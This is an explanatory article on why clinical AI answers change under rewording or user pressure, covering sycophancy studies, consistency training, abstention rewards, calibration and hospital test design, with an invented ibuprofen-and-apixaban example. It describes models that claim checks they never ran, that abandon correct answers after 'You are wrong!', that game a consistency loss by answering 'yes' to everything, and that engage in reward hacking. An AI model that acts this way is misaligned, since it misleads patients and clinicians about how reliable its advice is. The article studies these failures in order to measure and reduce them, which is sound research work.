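| Asked five wordings, four times each | "15 of 20 answers said to avoid ibuprofen." |
| Also compared the result with past questions | "On similar past questions, this advice was right about 7 times in 10." |

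The last two rows are easy to confuse. In the invented hospital record, "avoid" was right 70% of the time at this level of agreement, and "fine" was right only 46% of the time. "I'm 75% sure" would therefore be too confident for either answer, and much too confident for "fine".

A model that has run only once has not compared its answers to different wordings. It can still write "I checked this several ways", because nothing in how it chooses tokens requires the sentence to be true. A model that reasons before answering might write out a second version of the question and consider it, but this is still a single run, in which the first attempt influences the second. The model could then accurately write "I considered another reading", but not "I tested other wordings".

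False claims of this kind matter because people take repetition as a sign of reliability. Before their main experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants said they became more confident partly because ChatGPT had repeated the same answer. If an AI invents a check, it gives the user the same reassurance without the evidence. Even if the AI did check and the answers agreed, it shouldn't say "this is correct", because unanimous answers can be wrong, as Wang and colleagues found.

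The safest design has the software insert the counts into a fixed sentence, so the model can't change them. If no check was run, the system can say so when the user asks how sure it is. Printing that statement under every reply would add another generic disclaimer.

### When the user asks again

A patient who is unhappy with an answer may rephrase the question in the same conversation, but this doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 16 participants repeat each task with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to find faults in its own answer or telling it to try again. Participants kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in only 8.

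The model's input now includes its earlier answer and any pressure from the user. Yun and colleagues ran their four-message conversations about treatments with eight models. When two conversations favoured a treatment, they agreed on the direction of the evidence 78.4% of the time. When one favoured it and the other opposed it, they agreed 70.7% of the time. The gap was 7.7 points, compared with 3.0 for single questions, and for most models it grew as the conversation went on.

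Some of the increase comes from the baseline, which was 3 points higher in conversations than for single questions. The opposing conversations ran separately, so no model had its own contradictory answer in its context. The results suggest that repeated slant adds up, but they don't show whether models detect their own contradictions.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested a more direct challenge. Four models answered 200 maths and reasoning questions, then got either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" with no further information. The researchers counted how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right:

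| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 changed 54% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 71% after "You are wrong!". Each model changed far fewer after the other challenge, so a test that used only one challenge could have missed the problem in one of the models. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested, and results might differ on medical questions.

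Saadat and Nemzer also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100. They added the rating to a model's score when its answer was right and subtracted it when the answer was wrong. They interpret Gemini 3 Pro's score of 13,795 as good calibration. But a model with the same accuracy would have scored 13,800 with a rating of 100 on every answer ((169 − 31) × 100), so the score is no evidence that Gemini's ratings were lower when it was wrong.

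Medical claims can also sway models. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, added a false claim to exam questions, saying that other physicians had ruled out the correct option. Definite claims misled the models more than tentative ones, and claims attributed to experienced physicians misled them more than those attributed to novices. GPT-4o was the most easily swayed of the eight models, all of which are now old. The results probably overstate the problem, because at least some of the prompts included an instruction to choose the answer "accordingly". The false claim also came with the question, before the models had given an answer.

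Giving some weight to an experienced doctor's opinion is reasonable. The difficulty is deciding how much a user's message should count. One way is to ask how much more likely the user would be to send it if "fine" were right than if "avoid" were right. The table uses invented ratios, starts from an 80% chance that "avoid" is right and applies the losses from the earlier ibuprofen example:

| The user adds | How many times likelier if "fine" is right | Chance that "avoid" is right | Best response |
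|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 80% | Advise against ibuprofen |
| "I'm sure it's fine" | 1.2 | 77% | Advise against ibuprofen |
| "The doctor who prescribed my apixaban said I could take it" | 10 | 29% | Confirm with the doctor or a pharmacist first |

The user's insistence barely changes the probability that "avoid" is right, and repeated insistence should not change it further. A model that treated ten repetitions as ten independent pieces of evidence would lower that probability to 39%, although the user had added nothing new. The doctor's approval matters far more, but it doesn't justify saying "fine" straight away, because the patient may have misunderstood and a serious bleed is much worse than a short delay.

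The model should revise its answer when the user supplies a fact that could change the conclusion, or when the earlier answer contained an error. It should keep its answer when the user only repeats the request or expresses doubt. To help tell whether new facts or pressure changed an answer, software can ask the model the question again in a new conversation that includes any new facts but leaves out the pressure. A new fact is probably responsible if the answer changes there too, and pressure is the more likely cause if it changes only in the original conversation.

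A reply that holds the answer should give the reason again and say what would change it:

> I still advise against ibuprofen tablets, because nothing you've added lowers the bleeding risk with apixaban. If a doctor approved them, I'd check that the doctor knew you take apixaban. If you meant a gel, my advice may be different because much less of the drug reaches your blood, and I'd suggest asking a pharmacist.

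When the earlier answer was wrong, a vague apology isn't enough. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects examples from students' conversations with ChatGPT, including "I apologize for any confusion, but the correct answer is b) Mac", which followed a contradictory answer. This doesn't identify the earlier answer as wrong or explain the change. A patient may already have acted on the wrong answer, so the correction has to cover that too:

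> I was wrong to say earlier that ibuprofen was fine, because you had already told me that you take apixaban. Don't take any more ibuprofen tablets, and keep taking your apixaban. If you've already taken any ibuprofen, speak to a pharmacist or doctor today. Get emergency help if you have black stools, vomit blood or have bleeding that won't stop.

The reply points to a fact the patient can find in the conversation. It doesn't say "I misread your message", because the model has no reliable way of knowing why it gave the earlier answer. If the patient had not said until now that they meant a gel, the model would have no error to apologise for. The reply could say that the earlier advice was about tablets and that the advice for a gel is different.

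The user can also misremember the conversation, like the scripted patient who thanks the model for a recommendation it may never have made. If the system had advised against ibuprofen and the patient wrote "Thanks, I'll take it then", replying "You're welcome" would seem to approve of taking it. The reply should first correct the mistake: "I didn't recommend ibuprofen. I advised you not to take it with apixaban."

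## Training a model to be stable and to admit when it is not

Software can ask a model the same question in five wordings and report any disagreement without changing the model. A developer who can adjust the model's parameters can also train it to change its answers less often. A separate aim of training is to make the model signal, in a single reply, that its answer may be wrong or that the question lacks a needed fact. Training for consistency can make errors harder to signal, because a wrong answer that stays the same across wordings produces no disagreement to suggest it is wrong.

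### The consistency loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. A consistency loss is high when two wordings of a question produce different probabilities. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, applied one to MedGemma 4B and yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p \,\|\, p') + D(p' \,\|\, p)\right], \qquad D(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{a} p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{p'(a)}$$

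Here $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probability distributions over "yes" and "no" under the first and second wordings. If "no" gets 60% with one wording and 40% with the other, the loss is 0.081. The loss is 0 whenever both wordings give "no" the same probability, whether that is 60% or 1%, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer.

When trained on this loss alone, the model learned that shortcut. It answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Its accuracy fell to chance during the first pass through the training data, although its flip rate alone would have made it look nearly perfect.

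The researchers cured this by adding a term for accuracy, where $y$ is the correct answer:

$$L = L_{\text{consistency}} + \lambda\left[-\ln p(y) - \ln p'(y)\right]$$

They set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. Some invented probabilities for an X-ray with no pneumothorax show why "yes" to everything stops paying:

| Probability of "no" in each wording | Consistency term | Accuracy term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
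| 60% and 40% | 0.08 | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| 1% and 1% | 0 | 9.21 | 9.21 |
| 95% and 90% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

With 500 pairs of questions from the Boston set, the combined loss gave these results:

| Test set | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (158 questions) | 14.6% | 4.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| Valencia (250 questions) | 13.6% | 7.8% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

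The drop in flips on the Boston set is too large to be chance. The changes in accuracy could be chance, but 158 questions are too few to rule out a real loss of several points. The training method also now requires a confirmed answer for every training question.

### Labelled rewordings are not enough by themselves

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing or Guessing?* that standard training on reworded questions with confirmed answers barely helps. They built RoMed, a set of 144,000 questions about scans, X-rays and pathology slides, with changes to single words, whole sentences and the way a question expresses its meaning. On reworded yes-or-no questions from one of RoMed's three sources, training a medical model to give the right answer to every wording raised its accuracy only from 63.9% to 65.0%.

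A contrastive loss helped more. It trains the model to form similar internal representations for different wordings of the same question, and dissimilar ones for different questions. Accuracy reached 74.6% with this loss and 81.4% with both methods combined. According to the abstract, consistency improved by 50%, but the paper's own measures of spread fell by only 9% to 30%.

Both kinds of training depend on rewordings that preserve the question's meaning. If the training data treat "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" as equivalent for an X-ray that shows atelectasis, the model learns to ignore a difference that can change the correct answer. The same faulty paraphrase in a test would distort the score but leave the model unchanged.

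### How much of the model to change

In the *PSF-Med* tests, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared two further-trained versions of MedGemma 4B. Training adjusted five of the model's 34 layers, about 0.1% of its parameters, in the narrow version and all 34 layers in the full version.

| Version | Boston: accuracy / flips | Valencia: accuracy / flips | Hanoi: accuracy / flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3% / 6.7% | 59.0% / 13.1% | 57.2% / 12.7% |
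| Narrow training | 89.9% / 4.2% | 82.1% / 7.5% | 74.7% / 8.5% |
| Full training | 84.3% / 3.3% | 40.0% / 10.3% | 53.5% / 5.8% |

Full training gave the lowest flip rate in Boston and Hanoi, but the lowest accuracy in all three cities. A hospital in Hanoi that selected a model by flip rate would have chosen the least accurate of the three. The researchers suspect that full training led the model to memorise patterns in the text.

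A model can also be stable because it relies little on the image. With the X-ray replaced by a blank grey picture, MedGemma 27B gave the same answer 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the 4B model. The 27B model also had about half the flip rate on the same questions (9.4% against 18.2%), but some of that stability probably comes from answering from the text alone.

### Switching off one internal feature

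Developers can also reduce flips without retraining the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, to look for what changed when MedGemma 4B flipped. The feature that stood out was at 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung), and the model strongly favoured "yes". For "Is pleural fluid present?", the feature rose to 268 and the model slightly favoured "no".

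They then held this feature at zero for every question. As a simpler alternative, they rewrote every question into one template, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" The results for 4,407 Boston questions were:

| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy | Same answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% |
| Feature held at zero | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% |
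| Fixed template | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% |

Holding the feature at zero cut flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. If both figures are rates per question, that means about 210 fewer flips and 57 more wrong answers. The model also relied slightly more on the image, so it didn't become more stable by ignoring the image.

It is unclear what the feature represents. *PSF-Med* describes it as a response to formal language, while the researchers' other paper says it separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. For "Does this show X?", one paper gives the feature a value of 50 or less and the other gives 296. The fixed template can be used without knowing what the feature represents and works with commercial models, but only for questions simple enough to fit it.

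### Training without confirmed answers

Bias-augmented consistency training needs no answer key. The developer takes a neutral question, records the model's own answer $y$, and trains the model to give that answer when the question contains a misleading cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, write the loss as

$$L = -\sum_{x \neq x_0} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

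where $x_0$ is the neutral question, the other $x$ are its variants, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$. For the ibuprofen question, the target would be the "avoid" from "May a 67-year-old on apixaban take ibuprofen for knee pain?", and the variant would be "It's fine to take ibuprofen, right?" Answering "yes" to everything would no longer minimise the loss, because the targets come from the model as it was before training. If the neutral answer is wrong, however, the training copies the error into every other wording.

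*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with one that matches internal activations instead of answers. Sycophancy is agreeing with users whether or not they are right, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Matching answers defended better against jailbreaks, while matching activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. The tests were not clinical, but the methods target cues like a leading question about ibuprofen.

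### Rewards that favour guessing

None of this teaches a model to admit doubt, and a common form of training discourages it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it learns to guess. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) cites earlier work attributing confident errors to rewards of this kind.

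Subtracting $k$ points for a wrong answer changes the calculation. Answering then beats abstaining only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

where $p$ is the chance of being right. For the invented insulin cases, the emergency threshold of 50% corresponds to $k = 1$ and the ward threshold of 97.5% to $k = 39$. A single penalty trains a single threshold into the model, which can't suit both cases.

It is more flexible to train the model to state its confidence and let the surrounding software apply the threshold. This calls for a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to an honest probability. One such rule is

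$$R = 1 - (c - a)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Right/wrong reward | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right gives the model no incentive to state its confidence honestly. Under the scoring rule, if the model states confidence $c$ and its answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$, which is highest when $c = p$.

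Under this scoring rule, a model could collect the full reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for each right answer fixes this. The best average reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right becomes $1 + p^2$, so the model does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting that probability honestly. Pres and colleagues point out that this form of consistency, unlike the others they discuss, needs an outside source of correct answers.

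### Learning confidence from agreement

Confirmed answers are expensive in medicine, but a model's agreement with itself is cheap to measure. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, used agreement for most of the training and confirmed answers for the last step:

1. They collected 20 answers to each of about 560,000 general-knowledge questions and measured how many matched the model's main answer.
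2. They trained a small addition to the model to predict that share from the question alone, before the model answers.
3. They trained it further on 1,000 questions, this time to predict how often the model's answers were correct.

The AUROCs for one 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Source of the confidence score | Question sets used in training | New question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.736 | 0.702 |
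| Trained on agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Trained on 1,000 confirmed answers only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Trained on agreement, then 1,000 confirmed answers | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Trained on all 560,000 confirmed answers | 0.862 | 0.858 |

Training on agreement gave nearly the same signal as comparing 20 answers while requiring only one, and adding 1,000 confirmed answers made the signal much better than agreement alone. On one question set, agreement was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.554, but the final score reached 0.821. The model's activations evidently held information about errors that its repeated answers did not reveal. Measuring agreement with only two answers per question worked about as well.

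As with the semantic entropy probes, the agreement came from asking each question repeatedly in the same words, so the score would not necessarily show when rephrasing would change the answer. A hospital could do the last step itself, since it could realistically collect 1,000 confirmed clinical answers.

### Teaching a model to abstain

Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Abstain-R1, to say "I don't know" and name what is missing. Alongside a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

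| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

The model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and both abstained and correctly explained the problem on 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. Needless abstentions rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%, but reached 36.2% without the penalty for them.

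When a question is answerable, the reward still favours guessing over admitting uncertainty, because a wrong guess scores 0 and an admission scores −1. Abstain-R1 therefore learned to recognise incomplete questions rather than questions it is likely to get wrong. It would be more useful for an incomplete question such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" than for a complete but difficult case.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, needed only one training question. It asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the opening rate. Models often notice such a gap while reasoning, then invent a number anyway. Li and Gu used two copies of the same model and gave one of them an instruction to abstain if the question was unanswerable. They trained the other copy, which had no instruction, to match its probabilities, with ten updates of 32 attempts each. For Qwen3-8B, tested on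 744 questions in maths, history and science, the results were:

| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.1% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 90.0% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Trained on 1,120 questions | 91.5% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| Trained on one question | 89.1% | 85.9% | 2.6% |

Training the 4B model on the same question with the missing rate put back removed the gain, so the model learned to abstain because the rate was missing. The choice of question also matters, since two of the other unanswerable examples tested had almost no effect. The second row may be the most useful for a developer, because adding two sentences to the prompt achieved most of the improvement without training. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, those sentences worked better than training.

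The clinical evidence comes from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*. They trained four open models with 70 billion parameters on 17,057 hospital notes and the formal criteria for each diagnosis. In about half of all their notes, the evidence did not meet the criteria. The best untrained model scored 5.7% for recognising this kind of uncertainty, while the trained models, called ConfiDx, scored 59.4% to 65.8%. The trained models averaged 47.1% on diseases absent from the training data. They scored only 21.4% to 24.5% for explaining the uncertainty, even on diseases in the training data. A clinician could treat a ConfiDx warning as a reason to look again, but should not rely on its explanation of what is missing.

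### Does training in reasoning still make abstention worse?

Kirichenko and colleagues reported in *AbstentionBench* (2025) that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues used the same benchmark to isolate how reinforcement learning on maths problems affects abstention. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions where it should and on few others. The prompts did not tell the models that they could abstain.

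| Model size | Base model | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 54.3 | 60.3 | 45.4 |
| 4 billion | 52.1 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| 8 billion | 48.3 | 63.3 | 61.7 |
| 14 billion | 54.2 | 62.0 | 60.8 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the score at every size, severely for the smallest model and by 1 to 3 points for the rest. Three of the four still scored above the base model, because the earlier training on worked examples had helped more than reinforcement learning hurt. The effect persists in these small open models, but it is modest above 3 billion parameters. It may differ in the leading models, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning and may also reward abstention.

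Li and colleagues reduced the damage by first training models to judge which of two pieces of reasoning was more trustworthy. The 3-billion-parameter model then lost 4.9 points instead of 14.9. Training directly on refusals raised F1 further but made models refuse too often. At 14 billion parameters, accuracy on answerable questions was 8.5 points lower than with the comparison method.

### Stable errors are harder to find

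The two aims conflict when a system uses flips to decide which answers to check. In the first consistency experiment, MedGemma 4B got about 25 of the 158 Boston questions wrong before training and flipped on 23. Afterwards it got about 28 wrong and flipped on 7. A check for flips could therefore have caught at most 23 of the 25 errors before training, and probably far fewer, since models also flip on questions they get right. After training it can catch at most 7 of the 28, so it misses at least 21.

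In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether consistency training can strengthen a model's existing fault. They trained open models to have one of four faults, applied seven consistency methods and measured the fault again. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its tests instead of doing the task. Sycophancy usually got worse, decreasing in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

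Their explanation is that consistency training tends to remove faults that vary between versions of a prompt and reinforce those that stay the same. They also prove that when a method generates several answers and trains on the one with the highest score, this selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. The score can be the model's own confidence, in which case training would reinforce the habitual mistakes of a clinical model that is most confident in them.

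The sycophancy result seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with two of the same methods. The starting models may explain the difference, since Africa and Mani deliberately made theirs sycophantic first. A developer can't assume either outcome and has to measure sycophancy before and after training.

### The case for training consistency anyway

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should make self-consistency a training goal. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, and a sycophantic answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer to a neutral question. Judging whether two answers agree is also easier than writing the correct one, so a language model can do much of the checking. They accept that a model can achieve consistency trivially, for example by giving answers too cautious to contradict each other, and recommend also rewarding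 helpful and specific answers. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they leave open the question of when consistency becomes harmful rigidity.

This reply is strongest for ordinary use. A patient who asks about ibuprofen once never sees that another wording would have gotten a different answer, so a model that changes its answer less often when a question is rephrased is an improvement, as long as accuracy doesn't fall.

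The case for training a model to be stable is weaker for a hospital that hands over every question with conflicting answers, because this safeguard may stop working even as the model's flip rate improves. The hospital would then need another signal of error, and there is some evidence that one can survive the training. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's separate test, the further-trained MedGemma 4B flipped far less often, yet the entropy of its yes and no probabilities still predicted its errors well. Ni and colleagues' result also suggests that confirmed answers can teach a model to flag errors that are missed by checking whether its answers agree. But no one in these studies trained the same clinical model for both stability and calibrated confidence.

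An experiment to settle the question would start with one clinical model and make four versions:

- the original, with no further training
- one trained on reworded questions with confirmed answers
- one trained on the same questions with a consistency loss added
- one trained with the consistency loss and a scoring rule for stated confidence

The second version is meant to separate the effect of consistency from that of extra labelled data. Each version would then answer new questions from a different hospital. These questions would have confirmed answers, and their rewordings would come from a different source. The researchers would use a separate set of questions to choose the best warning signal for each version from flips, token probabilities and stated confidence. Each version would hand over the 20% of questions that looked most doubtful by its chosen signal.

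The error rate among the remaining 80% decides the comparison. If it is lower for the third version than for the second, the consistency loss removed more errors than it hid. If it is higher, the consistency loss made the system less safe, even if the flip rate and overall accuracy both improved. The fourth version would show whether training for honest confidence reverses that harm. Telling a 5% error rate from a 3% one would take roughly 1,500 answered questions per version, about ten times the 158 in the Boston test.

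## Testing how a system behaves when its answers are unstable

A hospital that plans to use a clinical AI needs to know how often rewording changes the system's answers, and what the system does when that happens. One test can measure both:

1. Choose questions to which clinicians have agreed the answers. For each question, they also agree whether the system should answer, ask something back or hand over.
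2. Add paraphrases that a reviewer has confirmed keep the meaning, and label any reframings.
3. Repeat every wording several times to get a repeat baseline.
4. Add controls, in which one fact changes and the answer should change too.
5. Run the complete system in a new conversation each time, and save the outputs, the model version and the settings.
6. Score how stable the answers are.
7. Score how the system responds to its own instability.

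A control for the ibuprofen question could be "May a 67-year-old on apixaban take paracetamol for knee pain?", where the expected answer is "fine". A system that answers "avoid" whenever a question mentions apixaban would give the same answer to every paraphrase of the ibuprofen question, but it would fail this control.

The tester should write down the expected new answer in advance. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) does this for models that interpret medical images. A second model changes exactly one clinical detail in a written explanation and records the answer the edited explanation implies. The test checks whether the answer changes to the recorded one, not just whether it changes. On a question with five options, a model that switches at random picks the expected option only one time in four.

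The effect of changing a patient detail is hard to interpret without also measuring the effect of harmless rewording. In *Compared to What?* (2026), editing the patient's gender changed the answer to 14.9% of 919 exam cases, and harmless rewording changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven cases, so most of the apparent effect of gender was probably general sensitivity to the prompt rather than bias.

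### Measuring stability

In this invented test, a system answers five questions about drug combinations, each in four wordings:

| Question | Correct answer | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| 2 | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| 3 | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Fine | Avoid |
| 4 | Avoid | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
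| 5 | Fine | Avoid | Fine | Fine | Avoid |

The same 20 answers give very different scores:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Flip rate per question | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Flip rate per rewording | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Same answer on every version (ReCon) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Right on every version (ReAcc) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The last two measures come from Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*. In symbols,

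$$\text{ReCon} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_{i1} = a_{i2} = \dots = a_{iV}], \qquad \text{ReAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_{i1} = \dots = a_{iV} = y_i]$$

where $a_{iv}$ is the answer to version *v* of question *i*, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and the bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Question 4 counts towards ReCon but not ReAcc, because the system gives the same wrong answer every time.

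ReAcc also measures worst-case accuracy across wordings, because it scores each question by its least successful version. This is stricter than scoring the whole test by its worst single column. Here no column falls below 60%, but a user who happened to choose the worst wording of every question would get correct answers to only 40% of them. Adding another version can lower ReCon and ReAcc but never raise them, so a tester should report how many versions were used.

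### ReMedQA's results

Cocchieri and colleagues tested 11 models on 3,154 medical exam questions, each in seven versions: the original multiple-choice question, one with the correct option moved to position D, one without option letters, one with Roman numerals instead of letters, one asking for the three incorrect options, one with the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options", and one with no options that asked for a free-text answer.

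| Model | Average accuracy | ReCon | ReAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 62.8% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 50.7% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 58.0% | 19.2% | 12.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same average accuracy, but the share of questions answered correctly in every version was 8.5 percentage points higher for GPT-OSS-120B. Medical training didn't reliably help. Of the three medical models compared with the general models they came from, two had a lower ReAcc and one a higher.

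One of the seven versions accounts for much of the drop from accuracy to ReAcc. GPT-5-mini got at least 80.8% right on six versions, but only 64.1% when "None of the provided options" was correct. ReAcc can't exceed the accuracy on the hardest version, so that version alone capped it at 64.1%. That version is also a different task, because the model has to reject every option that names an answer. A model that picks the closest remaining option may not have changed its assessment of the patient.

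The results therefore apply to exam formats, not to how patients and clinicians phrase things. Cocchieri and colleagues list paraphrases among the changes they have not yet explored. They also ran each version only once, with reasoning models at their default temperature, so some of the inconsistency is due to chance. ReCon and ReAcc would work just as well on verified paraphrases, with each version run several times.

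### Combining accuracy and consistency in one score

A hospital comparing several models may want a single number. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, proposed Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy, or CoRA:

$$\text{CoRA} = m\,[1 - (m - b)]$$

where $m$ is accuracy on the original questions and $b$ is the share of questions that the model gets right on every version. They gave four models 1,273 MedQA questions in 26 versions each, made by shuffling, removing or adding options:

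| Model | Original accuracy | Right on at least half of the versions | Right on at least 90% | Right on all | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

CoRA separates MedLlama3 from BioMedical Llama3, which look equal on accuracy alone. But its formula can also give a model a lower score for being more accurate. If the share of questions a model gets right in every version, $b$, is fixed, the score peaks when original accuracy, $m$, equals $(1+b)/2$, and falls as accuracy rises above that point. With the same $b$, MedLlama3 would have scored 0.35 instead of 0.32 if its original accuracy had been 0.59 instead of 0.74. A model with 50% accuracy that never got all versions of a question right would still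 score 0.25.

The second score avoids this by using the whole row of the table. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, plot the share of questions that a model gets right on at least a fraction $c$ of the versions, as $c$ rises from 0 to 1. Their CORE index multiplies the area under this curve by a measure of how close the curve is to a perfect model's, which is a flat line at 1. The usual way of calculating that closeness gives almost the same number as the area, so CORE is roughly the area squared. A model with an area of 0.7 would score about 0.49.

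Readers still need the full row alongside either score. A hospital that wants the same advice for every patient cares most about the last column before CoRA, while one whose software takes a majority vote over several wordings cares more about the "at least half" column. Both papers varied only the answer options.

### Tests that can't give credit for a good response

Most of these tests measure only whether the answer changes, and many can't record a sensible response to uncertainty. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded 3.2% to 8.7% of responses, and for two of the MedGemma models the main reason was hedges such as "possibly". They also excluded conditional replies of the form "If you're asking about X, then yes", though such a reply could be the best answer to a question about a "collapsed lung", which can mean two different findings.

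Other tests penalise such replies. Cocchieri and colleagues count a free-text answer that matches two options as both wrong and inconsistent, so a model that names the two most likely diagnoses fails. CoRA's program reads only the first token of each response, which must be a letter. A developer who selects by these scores would favour models that always commit to an answer.

A first step is to let the model express doubt. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) starts from 284 questions that compare a treatment with a control, and replaces the treatment with a made-up word, another medical term, something non-medical or a toxic substance. The model can answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain", so the researchers can count how often it chooses "uncertain".

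### Scoring the response

Suppose that a tester has 200 questions, and that repeated runs in several wordings show the answers to 40 of them to be unstable. The tester then puts each question to the complete system once, in a wording chosen at random, as a user would. A flag is any response that warns the user or avoids committing: a hedge, an instability report, a question back or a handover. The results of this invented test are:

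| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable answer | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Stable answer | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

Three measures describe this table:

- Recall is the share of unstable questions that the system flags: 30/40 = 75%.
- Precision is the share of flags that fall on unstable questions: 30/46 = 65%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of stable questions that the system flags: 16/160 = 10%.

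A tester needs all three, because a system could reach 100% recall by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by never flagging anything. The recall figure is based on 40 questions, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

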